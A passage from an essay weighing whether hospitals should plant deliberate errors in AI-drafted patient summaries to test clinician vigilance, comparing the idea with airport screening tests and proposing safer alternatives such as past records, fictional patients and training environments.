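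Suppose a hospital produces 50,000 drafts a year and plants a serious error in 2% of them. If clinicians miss two thirds of these 1,000 errors, as in the messaging study, the software has to remove about 667. If it failed to remove 1% of those, about seven planted errors would remain in patients' records each year. At one serious error per 20 summaries, the same drafts would also contain 2,500 serious errors that were not planted. If planting errors raised detection of these by one percentage point, clinicians would catch 25 more.

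That calculation depends on a gain in vigilance that the airport studies do not establish. It also leaves out errors that escape before signing, which automatic removal cannot prevent. Even if the totals came out in the program's favor, the hospital would have caused the seven errors itself, in the records of patients who may never have agreed to the risk.

Hospitals also have less need to plant errors than airports have to plant fake weapons. Real weapons are so rare that screeners' performance is almost impossible to measure without fake ones. Serious errors already occur in about 5% of AI summaries, while TIP puts fake weapons in 2.9% of bags. A hospital can therefore study the errors it already has, although finding them takes far more work than planting them. For now, this makes planting errors in current patients' records hard to justify.

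### Safer places to plant errors

The easiest alternative is to use records from past admissions. The NYU simulation already used real records, time limits and blinded editing. Researchers could plant errors in copies of the AI drafts, add flags to some of them and count the errors that remain after editing. This would put no patient at risk as long as the copies stay outside the official record, but it would still have the limits of a laboratory study.

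A hospital could make the test more like normal work by adding fictional patients to a clinician's list, much as airports show screeners entire fictional bags. Evans and colleagues did something similar when they inserted old mammograms into radiologists' daily workload. Some of the fictional patients' summaries should have no planted errors. The software has to keep these patients out of bed counts, bills and pharmacy orders, and delete them after the review.

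Fictional patients would not fool a ward doctor, who knows the patients on the ward, just as fictional bags do not work at an airport checkpoint. They suit clinicians who review summaries of patients they have not met, such as a pharmacist who checks discharge medication for several wards. For visit notes, a hospital could send actors to clinics that use ambient scribes, once the clinicians have agreed in general to such visits. The clinician could then compare the draft with a real conversation, and any planted error would concern an actor who does not need the treatment.

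Training copies of the electronic record are even safer, because nothing in them can reach a real chart. They are useful for teaching clinicians how to respond to flags and for checking that automatic removal works. But they measure everyday vigilance no better than a laboratory study does, because everyone who logs in knows the patients are fictional.
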